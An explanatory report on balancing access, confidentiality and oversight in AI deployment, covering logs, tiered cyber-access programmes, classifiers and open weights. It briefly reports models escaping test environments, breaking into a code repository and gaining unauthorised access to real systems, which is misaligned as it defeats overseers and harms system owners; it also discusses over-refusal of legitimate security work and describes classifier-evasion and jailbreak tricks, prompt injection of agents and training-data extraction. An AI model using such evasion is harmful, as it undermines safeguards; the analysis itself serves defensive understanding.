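# Trade-offs among access, confidentiality and oversight in AI model deployment

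## What is being traded off, and why learned models make it harder

Anyone who deploys an AI model, usually by letting other people send it requests, has to decide who may use it, who may see what those people send, and how anyone will notice when the model does harm. Large US banks faced all of these decisions at once in 2026. They wanted the strongest models on sale, but they work under rules about who may read their files, and the provider, Anthropic, wanted to keep a record of their traffic so that it could look for attacks. According to Scott DePasquale, who heads a group that includes the banks' security chiefs, eight members spent months working out with Anthropic who keeps the data and the encryption keys, how much an automated reviewer sees, and "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look" (quoted in Help Net Security, *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets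 your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, 2026).

*Access* means who can use a model, on what terms, and with which abilities switched on. *Confidentiality* means keeping prompts (the text users send), outputs (the text the model returns) and other private material from people who have no right to see them. *Oversight* is the ability to detect, investigate and stop harmful use of a model or harmful acts by it. Oversight usually depends on a *log*, which is a stored record of prompts, outputs or actions, or of who viewed them.

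The banks pressed for access and confidentiality and Anthropic pressed for oversight, but banks also want some oversight themselves, for instance to find out when somebody has stolen their login. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the companies it consulted had long monitored their own staff, and many mainly wanted any human reviewer to be one of their own people.

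### How the aims fit the security triad

The standard aims of computer security are confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Data Integrity* (Cawthra, Ekstrom et al., 2020), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls them the three pillars of information security. OpenSSF's glossary entry *CIA Triad* (2024) gives NIST's full definitions, in which integrity means guarding information against improper change or destruction, and availability means timely and reliable access to it. In *Perspectives on security* (2015), the computer scientist Butler Lampson traces the list to Willis Ware's work in 1970.

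Confidentiality carries over to AI models almost unchanged. Availability concerns whether a service works for the people entitled to use it. Access overlaps with availability but also covers who those people are. The older literature also dealt with stored records. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder's classic 1975 account, defines access as the ability to make use of information stored in a computer, whereas a customer of an AI model is buying something more like a skill.

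Oversight fits the triad worst. It serves integrity when, for example, it reveals that a thief has used a bank's login to have a model alter payment records. But when a paying customer uses a model to draft fraudulent emails, the provider's records are intact, its secrets are safe and its service is running. The victim is outside the system, and the triad doesn't cover outsiders. Accountability is closer to oversight. Lampson's *Computer Security in the Real World* lists it as a fourth heading and defines it as knowing who has had access to information or resources. Oversight also includes judging what people did with their access and stopping misuse.

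Each pair of aims conflicts in some cases. Access conflicts with confidentiality when a bank uses a model that runs on someone else's computers, because the bank has to send its text to those computers. Anthropic reports that adding another trusted data vendor requires a company to notify all its customers, update contracts and meet internal rules on storage and audit. A bank can avoid these steps by not using the model.

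Confidentiality conflicts with oversight over stored text. Under *zero data retention* (ZDR), the provider does not keep prompts or outputs once it has processed a request. This suits the bank, and it also suits a thief with the bank's login, because a stolen key produces requests that look ordinary one at a time, as Help Net Security notes. The pattern shows only in traffic collected over days or weeks, so somebody has to keep the traffic. (Anthropic's decision in June 2026 to keep it for 30 days started a dispute that led, by late November, to an early version of a system in which customers store it themselves, as described by Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*.)

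Access and oversight conflict when a bank's security team asks a model to find a flaw in the bank's payment software and write code proving the flaw is real, because an attacker would make the same request. Providers commonly let a *classifier*, a separate AI system that judges whether a request or output is harmful, decide what to block. Blocking the security team's request would be a *false positive*, a harmless request flagged as harmful. One purpose of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 release was to reduce false positives, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 with lower costs*.

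### Why ordinary software has it easier

Conventional systems face the same conflicts in a milder form. Lampson describes the usual arrangement as a guard in front of each valuable resource. The guard authenticates the requester, checks whether the requester may perform that operation on that object, and records the decision for auditing. Designers separate the guard from the object to keep the guard simple.

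Take a clerk in a bank's loans department who looks up a customer's balance in a database, and who then attaches a list of firms to a chat request and asks an AI model which of them run out-of-date payment software. The clerk may be assessing credit risk or picking a target. The two requests go through the same steps:

1. **Identify the person.** Both systems check a password or key. A thief who has stolen it gets past both.
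2. **Identify the operation.** The database receives a named function (read), a named table (balances) and a record number. The model receives a block of text. As far as the permission system can tell, the only operation is "send a message", and whatever the clerk is really after lies somewhere in the wording.
3. **Check the permission.** The database looks for the clerk on its access control list, which sets out who may use that table. The answer is yes or no, and it will be the same tomorrow. With the chat request, a person or a program has to read the text and estimate its purpose.
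4. **Produce the answer.** The database returns a row that already existed. The model composes something new, so a provider that cares what comes out has to check the output as well.
5. **Record what happened.** The database notes that this clerk read this record at 10:42 and succeeded. The balance itself need not appear. An equivalent entry for the chat, that the clerk sent 40 words and received 600, gives an investigator almost nothing to work with. A useful log would hold the text, and then it would hold the bank's secrets.

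Official logging rules match the database case in this comparison. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)* sets out NIST's logging controls as the US government applies them to cloud services. An audit record must show the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source and outcome, and who was involved. This list does not require the content of a document or message. An optional addition limits the personal information a record may contain. Recording what a user did and saw in a session is a separate control, which organisations are to develop with legal counsel.

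The difference between conventional software and learned models is one of degree. A bank clerk authorized to read balances can sell them, and no permission table will prevent it. Email providers have had to judge messages by their content since they began filtering spam. But permissions are enough for most of what a bank's database does, whereas every request to a chat model has to be judged by its content.

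### One skill for good and bad ends

Learned models make the trade-off harder because their abilities do not come in separate pieces. Programmers write a database's functions one by one and can leave out any that nobody should use, but a learned model acquires its abilities by training on huge amounts of text. A model that can find a bug for someone who wants to fix it can also find it for someone who wants to exploit it. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a help page on the company's most capable systems, lists software engineering, scientific reasoning and cybersecurity among the abilities that create elevated risk in the wrong hands, but customers also pay for these abilities.

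*Machine unlearning* tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) warns that it can also badly damage closely related, harmless knowledge, and that the standard tests can miss this damage because they cover subjects too far from the one removed.

The provider therefore has to judge requests by their content, and at any large scale it will use a classifier, which is itself a learned system. The classifier has no complete list of forbidden requests, so it generalises from examples and will sometimes block legitimate requests or allow harmful ones. Lampson observed that when permissions give people too little access, the problem is noticed at once because they cannot do their work, while too much access goes unnoticed until an audit or an obvious attack. Similarly, a provider will soon hear from a security team whose legitimate requests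 are blocked, but not from an attacker whose requests are allowed.

Correcting those errors means giving up some confidentiality. Anthropic still sees value in having a person review flagged material to confirm real misuse and clear false positives, and that person has to read the material. The company's argument for keeping the text at all is that some misuse can be detected only across many requests. According to Anthropic's help page, real-time classifiers still run for customers who have ZDR. However, those classifiers have less to compare each request with.

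### What deleting a log leaves behind

Developers can use stored conversations to train the next model as well as to catch misuse. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a review of leading developers' privacy policies, found that OpenAI and Microsoft disclose that they may train on user data and offer ways to opt out. Anthropic's policy required users to opt in until September 2025. Business customers get firmer promises, and Anthropic states that it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Privacy*, a guide for engineers, generally advises against using data collected for safety or security to train models for other purposes. Still, the text in a safety log can also be used for training, so keeping it out of the training data depends on policy.

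Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and some of the training text ends up encoded in them. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorisation from extraction, which people often confuse. A model has memorised a piece of training text if the text is stored in its weights in some form, and the text is extracted when the model reproduces it in its output. Not everything memorised can be extracted, so a failed attempt to get a passage out does not prove that the passage is absent from the weights.

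Overclaiming is just as possible. The field's usual standard for extraction is a match of at least 50 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or about 37 words. Cooper criticizes a study that credited models with reproducing up to 85–90% of a book. Its main measure counted matches of five words, and its prompts contained detailed summaries of the passages the models were supposed to recall, which may have leaked some of the wording. Cooper does not doubt the underlying effect, and stricter measurements support it. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, counted only long near-verbatim passages and still recovered substantial amounts of text from commercial models with safeguards, although most of their attempts yielded far less.

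Well-known books are an easy case because copies and quotations of them appear all over the web, whereas a private conversation might enter the training data only once. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) tested something closer to the private case by appending made-up secrets to chat conversations and putting each conversation into a small model's training data 1, 4 or 16 times. It then measured how much the model revealed that the text had been in its training data. Secrets made from rare tokens consistently leaked the most, and the other kinds leaked significantly only at 16 repetitions. Results from one small model can't establish the rate for large commercial models. I would not read them as a guarantee for the bank either, because a passing remark is probably fairly safe, but an odd project code name may not be.

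If a customer wants a conversation deleted after the provider has trained a model on it, deleting the log is quick but leaves the model's weights unchanged. OWASP AI Exchange recommends retraining the model when people withdraw their consent. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) also treats retraining as the gold standard, but calls it computationally prohibitive for modern language models. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* says a single large training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

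Unlearning takes less computation than retraining, but it depends on data the provider may have deleted. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) explains that all unlearning methods need "forget data", a prepared sample of what the model should forget. A provider that has kept its promise to delete a conversation after 30 days no longer has that sample.

Forgotten material also does not reliably stay forgotten. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments in which it came back after engineers stored the model's weights at lower numerical precision or trained the model further on related data. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes selective forgetting as possible, but current solutions as immature and guarantees of forgetting as an unsolved problem. For now, the dependable way to protect a conversation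 is to leave it out of the training data.

### Harm without a malicious user

Access control mostly guards against misuse by the person making the request. An *agent*, a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps instead of giving one reply, can also be misled by instructions in the material it reads. Lampson listed among the main weaknesses of computer systems "good but gullible programs" that take bad instructions from careless or hostile parties. An agent that reads web pages and email is regularly exposed to such instructions. According to Business Today's summary, Anthropic's assessment of its own Mythos 5.1 model found it more willing to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify, though less likely than earlier models to ignore constraints.

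An agent can also cause harm when nobody involved is hostile. Anthropic wants to detect agents that engage in destructive behaviour on their own, and on July 30, 2026 it reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Checking the user's identity doesn't help here, because an authorised user may have set a legitimate task. A reviewer has to follow what the agent did, step by step, and may also want its reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. In a bank, these records could include every file the agent opened.

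### Weights that nobody can recall

All of these controls depend on the provider running the model. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights the developer has published, so anyone can run it on their own machines. A bank that does this doesn't have to send prompts to an outsider who could read them, and it can keep and review its own logs. But the developer can no longer monitor the people who use the model, including those who use it to attack banks. It cannot close their accounts or make them run a classifier.

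Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines "revoke" as taking away access that someone previously had, which a developer cannot do once a model's weights are published. In November 2025 Ahmed and colleagues noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the commercial models they had tested, was no longer available in its developer's chat interface. Nobody can withdraw Llama 3.1 70B in that way. Earlier research had extracted entire books almost word for word from this open-weight model, and a corrected release would not change the copies people already have.

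## Deciding who may use which model

The five main ways to release a model, from narrowest to widest access, are to keep it inside the company, share it with a few chosen partners, run a *trusted access* programme that gives vetted users a model with some safeguards relaxed, sell it to everyone with the safeguards on, and publish its weights. As access widens, the developer gains users and knows less about each of them.

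| Option | Who uses the model | What the provider can see | What the provider can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Its own staff | Every request, output and reasoning trace | Any task, at any moment |
| Vetted partners | Organisations it has picked | Traffic, and which organisation sent it | A request, or a partner's access |
| Trusted access | Applicants it has approved | Traffic, who sent it and the stated purpose | A request, an account, or just the extra permissions |
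| General release with safeguards | Anyone with an account | Traffic, often from people it cannot identify | A request or an account, though a banned user may open another |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the files | Nothing | Nothing |

Every row except the last assumes that the provider keeps a log. Under ZDR, the provider has only what its classifiers detect while a request is running.

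Developers often release a model to a small group first and widen access later. GPT-5.6 Sol went to 20 government-approved partners in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday*, and by August OpenAI was running it as a general-purpose model with standard safeguards. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was open only to selected users when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it first on its index in late October.

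### Internal use and chosen partners

In August 2026 OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6 Astra, because of its hacking ability. Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that Astra had reached critical hacking abilities in safety testing, but The Next Web wrote that OpenAI could not rule them out. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework places "Critical" one level above "High". According to the company's *Safety overview* (2026), a Critical model with the right tools can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

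Oversight is most complete when a company's own staff are the users. For Astra and similar models, OpenAI isolated the systems more strictly, encrypted saved copies of the weights and monitored every task from start to finish, including the model's reasoning. The model also had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it. OpenAI didn't need customers' consent for any of this because the users were its own employees.

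Keeping a model in-house shuts out malicious customers, but the model itself can still do damage. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing the trade publication CyberScoop, reports that OpenAI's 5.6 models escaped internal test environments over the summer and broke into part of a major online repository of AI code. The Next Web identifies the repository as Hugging Face. Internal use also doesn't help people whose software has flaws the model could find.

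Sharing a model with only a few partners is meant to help those partners first. Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give organisations that secure critical software access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes the aim as giving defenders time to find and fix flaws before similar models went on general sale or reached attackers.

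The programme began with nearly 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, and Anthropic later invited about 150 more from over 15 countries, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. The second group added power, water and telecom companies and healthcare providers. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic chose them based on how much damage an attack on them could do, and estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

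Within weeks, the first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic figures reported in The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Brings Its Most Powerful Mythos AI Model to India*. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the web's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. Finding flaws only protects people once the flaws are fixed, and Anthropic said it would gradually shift the programme from finding them towards disclosing and patching them.

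A provider that limits a model to 200 partners can know each one, call its security chief and notice unusual traffic. But someone has to choose those partners, and may leave out a volunteer who maintains a small piece of code that much of the internet depends on.

### One model under two names

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched the same underlying model in two versions at the same price. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with a new set of classifiers, and Claude Mythos 5 went to Glasswing partners with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

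In the earlier example, the bank's security team wants code that proves a flaw in its payment software. If the team is using Fable 5, a classifier should recognise the request as cybersecurity work. Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, then answers instead, and the user gets a notice of the switch. Sending a flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it is called a *fallback*. If the team is using Mythos 5, the request goes straight to that stronger model.

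Anthropic planned a third combination for biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cybersecurity ones still on. These permissions restore part of what a database's access list provides, since biologists can get help with biology and security teams with hacking. However, a classifier still has to identify the subject of each request.

Most users lose little by using the safeguarded version. Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable performed essentially as well as Mythos. The versions released in November were also close. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, and attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. But an average over all sessions doesn't show how unevenly the safeguards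 affect users. A penetration tester, whose job is to attack systems with the owner's permission, will trigger them throughout the day, while a novelist may never do so.

Fable's weights contain all of Mythos's capabilities, so anyone who gets past Fable's classifiers is using something close to Mythos. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make a model fully resistant to *jailbreaks* (prompts that bypass its safeguards), so it aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch.

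Anthropic has since replaced its short partner list with an application process. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 6 October 2026) describes three tiers for security professionals, each covering the company's most capable models, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The generally available versions block most cybersecurity work. Vetted organisations can get access to Mythos 5.2 through this programme or a parallel one for life scientists. Mythos 5.2 users must accept 30 days of data retention by default, but eligible security customers who already have zero data retention can keep it until Anthropic's customer-hosted monitoring is available.

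A general release can have tiers as well. OpenAI put Astra, its first model at the Critical level, on general release on 3 September, about four weeks after delaying it. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users whom the company has flagged as potentially high risk. Two people with the same subscription may therefore get different answers to the same question, and the flagged user may not know why. The company also monitors all outside use in which Astra operates tools, looking for misbehaviour by the model.

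### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

OpenAI took a different route and trained separate models for security work. Its programme began in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company would also consider who was asking, because the wording of a security request often doesn't show whether it is meant for defence or attack.

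By May there were three levels, and OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how they differed on a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites:

- **Default GPT-5.5** declined to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and offered a version scanner and other defensive help.
- **GPT-5.5 with trusted access** wrote the exploit, along with a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on. When the user asked it to run the exploit against a live website, it declined.
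- **GPT-5.5-Cyber** built the live attack too.

In August OpenAI renamed and rearranged the levels. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general-purpose models with fewer restrictions. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work, beginning with GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each model completed requests involving advanced techniques such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. The older GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%.

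Blue made almost no difference on this test because it removes the classifiers that screen requests before they reach Sol, but does not change the training that makes Sol itself refuse some requests. OpenAI therefore needed a model with different training for the most sensitive requests. The test does not measure Blue's value for the everyday work it is meant for, such as reviewing code or analysing malware. It is also OpenAI's own test, and it counts whether a model responded, which is easier than producing a working attack.

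One of OpenAI's published examples shows what the top tier permits. The request was for a Mac tool that bypasses the system's password prompts and decrypts Chrome's stored cookies. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. A tester may need such a tool to show a client what an intruder could take, but attackers also commonly use stolen cookies to hijack accounts. Three months earlier, OpenAI had said that its safeguards would continue to block credential theft, among other things, for trusted users.

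At first the tiers mainly controlled how willing a model was to help with security work. OpenAI said that it had not meant GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than plain Sol at finding vulnerabilities and writing them up, apparently because its reports were sometimes shorter. But GPT-6 Cyber, released in November, beat Astra on most security tasks, including those Astra did not refuse, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). Some of its skill is therefore available only in a model restricted to approved customers, and jailbreaking Astra would not give an attacker all of it. Anthropic's arrangement lacks that protection, but OpenAI has to train and test an extra model each time.

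OpenAI's help page set out the tiers as follows in late November 2026.

| Model | Without Daybreak | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Reduced refusals |
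| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Existing users only |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

Blue has become less useful to defenders as the models have improved. In August it loosened the restrictions on Sol, then OpenAI's main general-purpose model. By late November, a defender with only Blue had to choose between the newest models with ordinary safeguards and older models with fewer. On a test of attacks against remote systems, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while Astra with Blue refused all of them, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026).

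OpenAI states that no contract or purchase guarantees approval. Applicants may have to verify their identity and describe their organisation, its security skills and the work they want to do. Individuals must be at least 18 and can apply only for Blue. Red was open to approved individuals in August, but OpenAI now accepts applications for it only from organisations. Everyone agrees to a policy against cyber abuse and may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. Since September, individual members have also had to log in with a hardware security key, a small physical device, so that a stolen password is not enough to gain access.

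Approval takes effect only when an administrator enables Daybreak for particular staff or projects. On the newer models, a user must also switch it on for each request. Sensitive work therefore reaches OpenAI already labelled, which makes it easier to monitor. GPT-6 Cyber has further conditions, including that requests sent through OpenAI's programming interface must come from an approved network address, so a stolen key is of little use elsewhere.

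Customers must arrange ZDR separately from Daybreak approval. A project with ZDR must set up Private Safety Processing, one of the safeguards OpenAI introduced for GPT-6 Cyber, before it can use that model. This is because a tier that blocks less in advance depends more on someone noticing misuse afterwards, and ZDR removes the record they would check.

Ordinary members may not pass Daybreak on to their own customers, but OpenAI runs a separate programme for partners. The Next Web reports that Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks can build the models into security products and client work. OpenAI has vetted those firms, but it presumably has to rely on them to vet their clients.

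### The June 2026 export-control order

Under both programmes, access depends on facts that the provider has already checked, but the rule that the US government imposed in June 2026 depended on a fact that Anthropic had not checked.

On Friday, 12 June, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched, the US government applied export controls to both models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The order required Anthropic to keep both models from foreign nationals inside or outside the United States. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, including Americans.

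On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier against the reported technique. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, after the general public had been without it for nearly three weeks.

A provider usually knows a customer's email address, payment details and network address. The network address gives a rough location, but this rule depended on citizenship. It barred a German engineer in Seattle but not an American in Berlin, and Anthropic's systems would have misclassified both based on location. A provider that cannot tell permitted users from forbidden ones has to admit both or exclude both, and under a legal order only excluding both is safe.

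Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards. Anthropic does not give the government's reasons. One likely factor is that Mythos users were a short list of organisations that officials could approve by name, which nobody could do for the users of a product on general sale. If so, knowing the customers counted for more than filtering their requests. (Approving an American organisation still leaves open what to do about its foreign employees.)

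The order may not have removed much danger. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. One was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which an order addressed to Anthropic could not restrict. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but others objected too. According to The Next Web, around 100 security researchers signed an open letter arguing that the restriction took the best models from defenders without removing any real risk.

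Still, the shutdown ended public access to every copy of the model, which no order can do once the weights are published.

### What an identity check costs

If a provider collected everyone's nationality in advance, it would hold passport details for a very large number of people because of a rule that might never return.

Tiered access relies on identity checks, which reduce users' privacy. Anthropic's policy of July 2026 covers identity documents and face data and involves an outside vendor. A thief can use a passport scan to impersonate its owner, and someone whose face data is stolen can't change their face as they would a password. The vendor is one more company that could suffer a breach. The check also makes the provider's existing logs more sensitive, because it can link a verified name to a conversation about an illness or a dispute with an employer.

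Qualifying for access is harder for freelance researchers than for employees. An employee can often rely on the employer's standing, and OpenAI has let organisations attest that their own login system resists phishing instead of having each member enrol separately. A freelance researcher has no employer to rely on and has to provide personal proof, which at OpenAI qualifies them for a lower tier of access.

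Verifying a user's identity, however, gives the provider only part of the information it wants. OpenAI lists three things it needs more confidence about before it widens access: who is using the model, which systems they are targeting, and whether the work is authorised. A passport helps establish only the first. A security consultant with a spotless record can still attack a system without the owner's permission, and a document check at sign-up does not show who is using the account six months later. Hardware keys help confirm who is using the account, but to judge whether the work is authorised, the provider relies mostly on the user's word and on monitoring.

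Some rules depend on only one fact about the user. Daybreak checks whether an individual is 18, and Astra applies different limits to users under that age. The usual ways of checking age are poor. People can easily lie when they enter a date of birth, and a passport scan discloses their name, photograph and document number when only their age group is needed.

Cryptographers have worked since the 1980s on *anonymous credentials*, which let people prove a fact about themselves without revealing who they are. A typical scheme has four steps:

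1. A body that already knows the person, such as a passport office or a bank, issues a digitally signed credential containing facts such as date of birth and nationality.
2. The person keeps the credential on a phone.
3. When a service asks whether the user is an adult, the phone produces a *zero-knowledge proof*, a calculation showing that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Here the statement is that the phone holds a validly signed credential with a birth date more than 18 years ago.
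4. The service checks the proof against the issuer's public key. It learns that the answer is yes, and gets no name or birthday.

If such credentials had been in wide use, Anthropic could have kept American users connected on 12 June without storing any passports. But the credentials would weaken oversight, because a provider that doesn't know who its users are can't identify them to the police, and a banned user could return unrecognized. Designers can address the second problem by having the credential generate a fixed code for each service. A person then always has the same code at one provider and an unrelated code elsewhere, so a provider can ban someone permanently without knowing their name. People can still lend their phones, and the system depends on the issuer's honesty.

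The method suits limits based on age and perhaps nationality, but it is a poor fit for Daybreak Red, because OpenAI's decision there depends on which organisation is asking and what it intends to do.

### Open weights and Kimi K3.1 Pro

When a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run the model without an account that the developer could check. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. By early December the model led the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, as Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Moonshot can log and filter the traffic on its own servers, but it receives no logs from copies that other people run, so it had to build any precautions for those copies into the model before publishing the weights.

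The company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. According to The Next Web's October report on the release, this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous version had scored 33%, so the score still rose by 48 points, about a sixth less than it would have without the filtering.

That reduction is real but modest, and it doesn't require anyone to read users' messages. It is most likely modest because much of hacking is programming, and a model that has become far better at programming can work out a good deal that was not in its training data. A determined user can also train the published weights further on the missing material.

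### The argument over wide access

One argument for wide access is that restrictions hinder cybersecurity defenders. Axios reported that many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models. The Vanguard USA cites security researchers who told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers using open-weight models with the guardrails removed. If the researchers are right, restricting hosted models mainly affects people who follow the rules.

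Scientists have a similar complaint, because at launch Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic estimates that its own protein designers sped up parts of drug design about tenfold using Mythos 5. In blind comparisons, its scientists preferred Mythos's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. These are the company's figures for its own product, but if they are even roughly right, most biologists were losing a good deal because they were outside the programme.

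Tiered access also gives a few companies, sometimes together with one government, the power to decide who gets the most capable tools. Those companies also use the tools themselves. The second round of Glasswing included NATO, the payments network Swift and the owner of the New York Stock Exchange, according to Financial Times reporting cited by The Free Press Journal. There are good reasons to protect such bodies first, but a small company has nobody to appeal to if its application fails, and may end up buying protection from a large security firm whose application succeeded. After the June order, Anthropic itself called for a durable and transparent process for government involvement in releases.

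The case against wide access is largely that attackers could use a model to find flaws before maintainers have fixed them. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 high-severity flaws in Firefox, which its makers had already searched with several earlier AI models, and to develop working exploits for 948 of 1,724 Linux kernel vulnerabilities. ETV Bharat reported that when the model launched in November, OpenAI had sent maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches, and that work on other fixes was continuing. If the model had been open to everyone that day, attackers could have looked for the same flaws before the repairs were finished. Maintainers have to fix every flaw and then persuade millions of people to install the update, because an attacker needs only one that is unrepaired.

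Restricting access gives defenders only a temporary head start. At the time of the Glasswing expansion, Anthropic expected other companies to match Mythos Preview's hacking ability within six to twelve months, possibly without equivalent safeguards. The dispute is therefore largely about whether defenders can make use of that time. Browsers update themselves within days, so a few months of restricted access can be enough to fix many of their vulnerabilities. The control software in a power station may go years without an update, so a six-month delay helps much less. The Next Web called OpenAI's similar bet on giving defenders a head start reasonable but impossible to falsify, and pointed out that everyone who runs the affected software would suffer the consequences if it is wrong.

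The two sides disagree less about hosted models than their argument suggests, because most people's work never involves the disputed requests. Defenders could get much of what they want from faster approvals, a Blue tier that covers current models and a way for individuals to join the higher tiers. If a provider widens hosted access too far, it can narrow it again, as Anthropic did within a day in June. A provider can't withdraw published weights, so the case for waiting is much stronger for weights than for hosted access, at least while the most dangerous vulnerabilities the model has found remain unpatched.

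## Setting the filters that block requests

When a hosted model is open to everyone, the provider relies heavily on classifiers that run while the user waits. Anthropic's classifiers can act on the request or on the answer as the model produces it.

Suppose again that the bank's security team asks for code proving a flaw in its payment software. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes an early version of Anthropic's arrangement. An input classifier checks the team's whole prompt. If the prompt passes, the model starts writing, and after every token an output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If that estimate crosses a limit, the system stops the answer mid-sentence. Because the check runs token by token, the user can watch the answer appear instead of waiting for all of it to be checked.

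The classifier needs the text only while the request is running, so a real-time filter has little effect on confidentiality until a person has to check what it flagged.

### Where to put the threshold

The classifier scores each request from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), and the provider picks a threshold above which it treats a request as harmful. If the security team's request scores 0.7 because the team states openly what it wants, and an attacker's more carefully worded request scores 0.6, a threshold of 0.65 blocks the team and serves the attacker. At 0.5 the filter blocks both, and at 0.8 it blocks neither. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but blocks more legitimate work, and raising it does the reverse. To reduce both kinds of error, the provider needs a better classifier or more information about the user, which the trusted access programmes supply.

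Since missed attacks tend to go unnoticed, researchers usually set how often a filter may block legitimate work, then test how much harm gets through. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) chose most of their thresholds so that a classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They then offered bounties for getting past the classifier.

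### How filtering became cheap

Anthropic trains its classifiers using a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. The chemical weapons list allows content explaining high-school chemistry but forbids content on purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes sample requests and answers for each category. These are translated, rephrased and combined with known tricks for evading filters before the classifier trains on them. To change what the filter blocks, the company edits the list and retrains the classifier.

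In automated tests, the deployable version of the 2025 system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It also raised refusals on ordinary Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computing power.

Cunningham and colleagues later found two weaknesses in this design, both because it checked prompts and answers separately. An attacker could scatter a request among harmless material, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the question. Such tricks also make the model perform worse. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 32.3% under one trick and 49% under another. Since the drop varied this much, someone may find a disguise that reduces performance even less.

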